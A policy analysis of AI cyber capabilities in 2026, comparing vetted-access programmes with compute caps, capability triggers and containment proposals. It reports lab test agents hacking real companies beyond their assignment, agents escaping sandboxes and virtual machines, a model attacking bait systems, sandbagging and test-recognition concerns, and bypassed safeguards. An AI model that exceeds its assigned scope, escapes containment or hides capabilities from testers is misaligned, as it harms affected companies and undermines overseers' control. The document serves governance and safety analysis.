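OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added further tiers, with the highest offering a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

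| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users each | penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users each | attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
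| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | fewer refusals for defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | penetration testing, exploit development, specialised cyber models |

OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue must be an adult on a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds that the company monitors use and requires legal attestations. Users of GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and released in November, need separate approval in addition to Red and can send requests only from internet addresses registered in advance.

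OpenAI compared its access tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for the public and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent for Red users. The low Blue figure is expected, since OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for this kind of work. But with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gives Blue users the same safeguards as the public even for defensive work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a complaint from security researchers that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Based on OpenAI's numbers, the complaint seems fair for anyone who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a maintainer will act on it.

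Both companies also let approved security firms use the models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the company's partners. A hospital can hire one of them to test its network without getting access to the model. This helps more defenders while creating fewer accounts for an attacker to steal than if each defender had its own, but the hospital has to be able to pay.

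### What a head start buys

Vetted access gives defenders a strong model so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable one. The case for it depends on how long that head start lasts, which is until someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but those companies could restrict access too. AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months is probably a better guide to when the head start will end.

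Suppose defenders need 30 days with the new model to find a particular flaw, and maintainers then need 14 days to write a patch, which is the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws. A head start of 4 months, or about 122 days, would leave 78 days for everyone to install the patch, and a head start of 7 months would leave 169 days.

That is enough time for a browser, which updates itself within days. Ordinary organisations are slower. Verizon reported in 2024 that they took about 55 days after patches were released to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and that about 8 per cent were still open after a year. They probably take longer to fix flaws not yet known to be exploited. A power company that can only install patches during a yearly shutdown is slower still. If the patch arrives at a random point in the year, the chance that the shutdown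 falls within the window is about 21 per cent for a 78-day window and 46 per cent for a 169-day one.

| | 4-month head start | 7-month head start | 4 months plus a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days left for installation | 78 | 169 | 443 |
| Browser | finished | finished | finished |
| Ordinary organisations | more than half finished | more than half finished | about 92% or more finished |
| Power company | 21% chance of finishing | 46% | certain to finish |

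The last column shows what a cap might add, if it delayed the attackers' model by one year.

These figures are optimistic for operators who are slow to install patches. Attackers may not need a frontier model to work out a flaw from its patch, and if so, a longer head start doesn't protect against them. The figures also hold only if someone writes a patch, and Anthropic knows of no patch for most of the open-source flaws it has reported.

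One head start also doesn't let defenders fix every flaw that later models can find. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of Firefox flaws with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Defenders had the new model first, so this is also a case of vetted access working. But they will need a similar lead with every generation, and each lead must last long enough for them to fix what the new model finds.

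Better patching also leaves attackers other ways in. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's latest report, which found that attackers began 31 per cent of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability and 13 per cent with stolen credentials. The first share is large enough to make a head start on patching worthwhile, but even if defenders used it perfectly, it would not prevent the more than two-thirds of breaches that begin in other ways.

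### How vetted access fails

The most predictable way for vetted access to fail is for an open-weight developer to catch up. GLM-5.2 has already matched Opus 4.6 on short exercises, and the users of ARTEX needed nobody's approval to attack with DeepSeek's models. Any safeguards in published weights are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing.

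Theft of the weights would have the same effect, only sooner. Little public evidence shows how often this happens, and the best-known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the files. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted them online within about two weeks. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither model was much use for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid the risk of leaks by approved users, who send requests to a server and never receive the weights. The companies still have to keep out foreign intelligence services, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' safety frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled ones.

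An approved user might also misuse the model, or lose an account to someone who does. Neither company reports in its programme documents how many approved users it has removed, so outsiders can't estimate the rate, but the danger grows with the number of users. If one organisation in a thousand lost control of its access each year, a programme with 200 members would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one case that year, and one with 5,000 would almost certainly have one. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. At the same rate, 200,000 members would mean about 200 cases a year. The company could at least cut off a thief by closing the stolen account, which it couldn't do if the model itself were stolen.

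Attackers have defeated the safeguards on public models before, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, and reports of ways around that model's safeguards soon led the United States to suspend foreign access. Nobody has published how many attackers got through. Still, safeguards were a weak basis for a public release when Anthropic had considered the problem unsolved a week earlier.

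Vetted access offers no protection when a laboratory's own agents cause the harm. No outside user was involved when test agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face and other real companies. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. In a test that tempts the model to attack a service outside its assignment, GPT-6 Cyber kept to its assignment 99.93 per cent of the time, up from 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack*. This cut the violation rate by a factor of nearly 80, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test may resemble the simulation used in training. In other controlled tests, Help Net Security reports, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to close the gaps, but they also suggest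 that laboratories can't assume their test environments will contain the next model.

### Who may defend themselves

All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. The choice was less narrow than it looks, because people everywhere benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs its software. But the NotPetya attack began through a Ukrainian accounting package, and the maker of such a program would probably not appear on a list chosen for worldwide reach.

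The June expansion brought in more countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, also received access. The verification scheme then let anyone apply, but Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. The US government therefore helps decide whether a Brazilian grid operator can get the model's full help in attacking its own control systems. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse,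 but they can exclude an honest hospital because of the country it is in.

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that advances in AI have made middle powers (countries with some international influence but less power than the United States or China) anxious about their cyber security. It also argues that earlier cyber crises show these countries are stronger together. The argument has some merit, because a group of countries could negotiate guaranteed access, pay for a shared team to test their hospitals and power companies, and pass the results to one another. The reported access for NATO and ENISA is a small step in that direction.

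Cooperation would still leave defenders dependent on a foreign supplier. In a May commentary on Mythos, republished by Wired-Gov, the British defence think tank RUSI asked how the United Kingdom could minimise its strategic dependence and stay capable in cyber defence. Britain is better placed than most because AISI can test the strongest American models. But being allowed to test a model does not mean being allowed to use it on every water company's systems. PoliticsHome reports that much of the country's critical infrastructure runs on old systems that urgently need modernising. The American suspension in June showed how quickly foreign defenders can lose access.

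A Chinese supplier might give other countries a choice. Joyce Hakmeh of Chatham House told PoliticsHome that the Chinese were "not too far behind". But China's draft export rules would require a licence for AI that helps find vulnerabilities, so countries outside both blocs could end up needing permission from one of two governments. For now they can download open-weight models without permission. Some defenders therefore can't count on any other strong models, even though open-weight models also shorten the defenders' head start.

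### Access control and a cap on the same tests

| | Vetted access | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using a company's hosted model | makes it harder | prevents it only for models not yet trained |
| Attackers running published weights | no effect | delays stronger ones |
| Accidents in laboratories | no effect | prevents those that need a larger model |
| Use by the developer's own military | little effect | limits it if there is no exemption |
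| Main cost | refusals, delays and unequal access | lost gains from larger training runs in every field |
| Who must cooperate | every developer near the frontier | every state with large data centres |
| Likeliest failure | someone publishes a comparable model | training becomes cheaper, or a state cheats |

Vetted access burdens most users much less than a cap would. On a test of scientific programming work, Anthropic reports 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. If that is typical, the public loses less than a percentage point of performance outside security, whereas a cap would have prevented both models if their training exceeded the limit. Vetting burdens security workers more than it does the general public. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team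 Access in two weeks, but says high demand is making the second take longer.

A company can also start vetting users on its own, which makes vetted access far easier to begin than a treaty, and it can change the rules in a week if they fail. But vetted access is more fragile, because a single developer that publishes its weights can make all the others' vetting ineffective. A cap would bind that developer too, if its government enforced it.

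Vetted access is a reasonable substitute for a cap if the main worry is criminals using hosted models. It is a poor substitute if the worry is laboratory accidents, which happen before any user is involved, or states, which can train their own models or steal other people's.

### Using a cap to lengthen the head start

The two measures could also work together. Toh and Jain argue that society needs limits both on how capable a system may become and on who may use it. They would let national safety institutes or a standards body decide who gets access, which would at least take that decision away from the companies.

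Combining a cap with vetted access could give defenders more time. A cap of 10^25 FLOP might delay an open-weight model of Astra's class by one to three years. If companies kept their existing models behind vetted access in the meantime, defenders would have that much longer to use them. In the earlier example, one extra year would raise the power company's chance of patching in time from 21 per cent to 100 per cent, as long as attackers couldn't work out the flaw from the patch.

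A cap would also limit defenders' next model. Without one, defenders get a short head start with each new generation of models. A cap would give them a single long head start, which would shrink as open-weight developers caught up and would not be renewed. The backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that defenders currently need time more than better models, but that would change if the next models could write and test reliable patches on their own.

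States could avoid this trade-off by restricting publication instead of training. Developers could train models above a certain level but not release the weights, much as Toh and Jain propose for their highest tier. Defenders would keep getting better models, programmers would keep most of the benefit, and inspectors could detect a published model without searching for hidden clusters. The rule would do nothing about laboratory accidents or military use. It would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. China's draft licence requirement for exporting the weights of models above 10^26 FLOP is a possible starting point, although GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro seem to have used only about a tenth of that compute.

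Countries without their own laboratories would have the most reason to object, because the rule would make them depend entirely on access programmes that others control. A government that wanted their support would probably have to offer them an enforceable right to use the hosted models for defence, and let them appeal rejected applications to someone other than the company or the US government.

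## Could cyber capability serve as a warning trigger instead of setting the cap?

Hacking tests could trigger action under a treaty without setting its compute cap. States could choose a cap because they fear superintelligence, or leave the number open at first, and agree that certain test results would lead to an inspection, a pause or a lower cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24. A fixed cap alone would allow that model however well it hacks. With a trigger, the treaty's technical body would test the model on a simulated network. If the model took over the network often enough, the developer would have to stop training and secure the weights while the parties considered a cap below 4 × 10^24. The draft by Scher and colleagues could include such a rule, because its technical body can already pause monitored runs that show worrying abilities.

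A warning trigger requires little of developers beyond testing until a test sets it off. But it is useful only if the warning comes early enough for governments to act.

### Why hacking suits a trigger

A program can check whether a model has recovered an administrator's password. Testers need human raters to judge whether a model manipulates people, and the raters may disagree.

Testers can also repeat a hacking test until chance matters little. Suppose a model triggers a pause if it takes over a test network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fail to trigger the pause 38 per cent of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 8 successes, it would fail to trigger the pause only about 6 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would set off a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. At $168 an attempt, the price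 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, the 40 attempts would cost less than $7,000.

Hacking skill also affects whether other safeguards work. Laboratories confine a model under test with software barriers and keep its weights on servers it isn't supposed to reach. In tests led by experts, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Such a model might escape its test environment or help a thief copy another laboratory's weights. Someone who worries only about losing control of AI therefore has a good reason to watch cyber scores, even if they would never base a cap on hacking.

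### How a test could miss the danger

Tests of cyber capability quickly become less useful. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means the test can't distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI also worried that the published flaws had contaminated the result, so it built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Treaty testers would likewise have to keep replacing their tests, and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But a government whose company had to stop an expensive run would want to see the test used to justify the decision.

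A hard test may give no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run that finished. A trigger based on success on that range would have gone off only once a model could do the whole task reliably.

States could allow for the time they need to respond by setting the trigger below the level they consider intolerable. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold in the six months governments might need to respond. To stop models from handling 40-hour tasks, governments would have to start responding when models could handle tasks of about 17 hours, or 10 hours if the length doubled every three months.

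Low scores are harder to trust than high ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could also train a model to fail the test. Testers can make both less likely by switching off refusals and giving the model some extra training on hacking tasks before the test, but they need access to its weights.

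A related problem affects tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave models very hard exploit tasks and used the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the bait in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to better alignment, which may be right, but a model that recognised the trap would also score zero.

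A developer can also lower a model's cyber score honestly, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. If states used hacking skill as a sign of general ability, such a model could become much more capable in other ways without triggering the warning. A test of finding flaws would probably give a better warning of general ability than a test of exploiting them, because skill at finding flaws follows coding skill more closely. But it would also trigger the warning much earlier, perhaps for models that few people consider dangerous.

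The testers' choice of scaffold and token budget affects the result as well. The Frontier Model Forum says developers don't standardise the tools and prompts they give models, which makes their results hard to compare. A treaty could specify a standard set-up, but testers would have to re-examine old models whenever attackers found a better one, because it might put a model above the threshold without any change to its weights.

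Finally, testers need a model to test, and once one exists, someone can steal its weights. A cap forbids the run before it starts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, based on evaluations of an existing model over the previous few days. Testers could examine copies saved during training and stop a run early, but they would have to keep testing through post-training, which can add a lot of skill late, as it did for GLM-5.3.

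### What OpenAI did when its trigger went off

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the closest thing to a working cyber trigger. As the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, a model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting useful flaws, in either case without human help. "Critical" covers models that can break into hardened systems without human guidance.

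*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the framework's High level vague and its Critical level extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which people approved the main steps, roughly fits this description.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes OpenAI's promise in the framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which the company would write itself.

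The first dispute was over whether a model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI said that the models had found and used a zero-day in the attack, according to Platformer. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that an internal model seemed to have met the Critical definition. But a break-in at one company doesn't prove that a model can defeat "many hardened" systems, as the definition requires, so OpenAI could still disagree. It later named Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, as its first Critical model.

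OpenAI did pause some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back certain larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer. It restarted a large frontier run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released it broadly on 3 September. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so it isn't clear how much delay the Critical finding caused by itself. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

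The delay probably made Astra safer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra also has other safeguards. Still, one company wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests, judged the result and decided when to resume.

A treaty could give the last three jobs to an outside body such as AISI, which would need guaranteed access to models. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

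### Other companies' thresholds, and the European code

The Frontier Model Forum's February report lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Meta's first threshold would be the easiest to turn into a test. It is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing every patch and using multifactor authentication. Testers would still have to decide whether anyone is defending the network.

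The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as best practice in security. It recommends judging several kinds of evidence together, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible advice for a company, but it would make a treaty harder to apply, since governments could disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count. The Forum's other suggestion, which would suit a treaty better, is that developers use training compute to pick out models that need attention, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

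Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors. If every company may loosen its thresholds when a rival does, all the thresholds can rise. The scores cover only the published documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

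European law gives these frameworks some force. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary for this purpose. The code lists cyber offence among four risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. But the code sets no pass mark for hacking tests, and signatories define their own risk levels. The EU places models under scrutiny at a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it has not set a common cyber test result that would stop a model.

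### Red lines

Scientists have proposed firmer limits, known as red lines. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This red line limits what a model can do, regardless of who owns it, so it comes close to the preventive aim of a cyber-based cap. But the statement gives no figure for "serious". Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 smart contracts in simulation, which could already count as serious.

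In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians signed a letter calling on governments to agree "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, notes that the letter suggested ways to reach an agreement but did not demand particular steps. The campaign's list of possible red lines included a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. That ban is weaker than the Beijing line, because a company could train such an agent as long as it controlled who used it.

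### When could states relax a cap?

A treaty also needs a rule for loosening the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a country may leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. An accurate condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. A condition that preserves sovereignty leaves each state a plausible way out if it changes its mind. The fourth test is precedent, which he considers least important. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, then verifiability. His grades on these three include:

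| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium |
| A single global AI project | medium | high | low |

Preparedness includes both safety research and society's ability to withstand attacks. The parties could therefore tie the cap to a measured fall in patching time, for example by agreeing to raise it once operators of critical infrastructure install half of all serious patches within 14 days. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations in general took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

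This condition is not very accurate. If nine operators patch in 10 days and the tenth takes a year, the median is 10 days, but the tenth may still lose its power station to an attack. A limit that 95 per cent of operators had to meet would be better. In the earlier made-up example, stronger models helped defenders who could finish a repair within about 118 days. Negotiators could look for the real equivalent of that figure. The measure would still not cover stolen passwords or flaws for which nobody has written a patch. Faster patching would also be no reason to lift a cap that states had adopted because of superintelligence.

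AI companies would have an incentive to meet the condition early. Some might lobby to exclude inconvenient old machines from the count. Others might pay water companies to replace those machines, which would be a good outcome.

Some systems would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors can scan servers on the public internet and often see which version of a program they run, but they can't see inside a power company's control network without permission. The records inspectors would need amount to a list of places to attack, so governments would resist sharing them with rivals. An auditor could publish only the totals, but each state would have to trust the auditor.

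The effect on sovereignty depends on who can block an increase in the cap. If every party had to meet the target, one country could block the increase for all the others, either because its equipment was old or because it preferred to keep the cap. If the target applied to an average, hospitals in a country with old equipment would face stronger attack models before they were ready. A vote after the measurement would preserve more sovereignty than an automatic increase, but it would be harder to predict whether the cap would rise.

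Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties hadn't agreed on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. But if the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, a cap of 10^25 would hold back a model comparable to the strongest closed models for only about 2.2 years, so the agreement would need a condition for tightening the cap long before anyone discussed relaxing it.

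He also considers restricting capabilities directly, for instance by banning systems that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level on their own. Such a rule might not need a condition for relaxing it, because it would target the danger itself. For now, he prefers a limit that is easier to verify, since nobody has a definition of capability levels that holds up when developers try to get around it.

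### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter prompted by the laboratory break-ins. Infocom later counted 499 signatures. The letter uses cyber capability as the trigger for isolating a model and sets no limit on the model's training compute.

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three requests. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and at first disconnect the models from outside networks by default, which is known as air gapping. An international body should set standards for giving models more access safely, and should keep a record of containment failures. Organisations should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

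According to the news site Arab48, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, compared the reporting to how the whole aviation industry learns from accidents. He added that countries could cooperate on reports without adopting the same regulations. That makes the proposal easier to accept than a cap, though the proposal has no legal force. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation.

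Disconnecting test environments from the internet would do more to prevent laboratory accidents than most caps. It would apply even to a model like Muse Spark, which a cap based on attack tests might have allowed. A laboratory could also do it immediately and keep its model. But Anthropic's break-ins happened because a partner had left a test environment online by mistake, and a rule against this won't prevent such mistakes unless someone checks that environments are offline. People also carry files to disconnected computers. Stuxnet is widely thought to have reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls on a USB stick.

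The rule is harder to apply to models in ordinary use, because a programming agent often needs the internet to fetch software or test a website. If "cyber-capable" covered every model that can find a flaw, it would include common coding assistants. The proposed body would therefore need its own threshold and would face the same testing problems.

Disconnection would not have hindered Vapor Panda, whose operators deliberately connected a model to the networks they wanted to attack. It also would not stop a developer from publishing a stronger model that the group could use next. A cap could delay that model if it were low enough and came into force in time.

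The letter's register of failures could still help governments run a cap by showing whether models were escaping more often. Governments would have to count failures per test run, since a laboratory that tests more will find more. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs is a rate of about two per 100,000. Even that rate depends on how carefully a company searches its records, since a company that never searched would report no failures.
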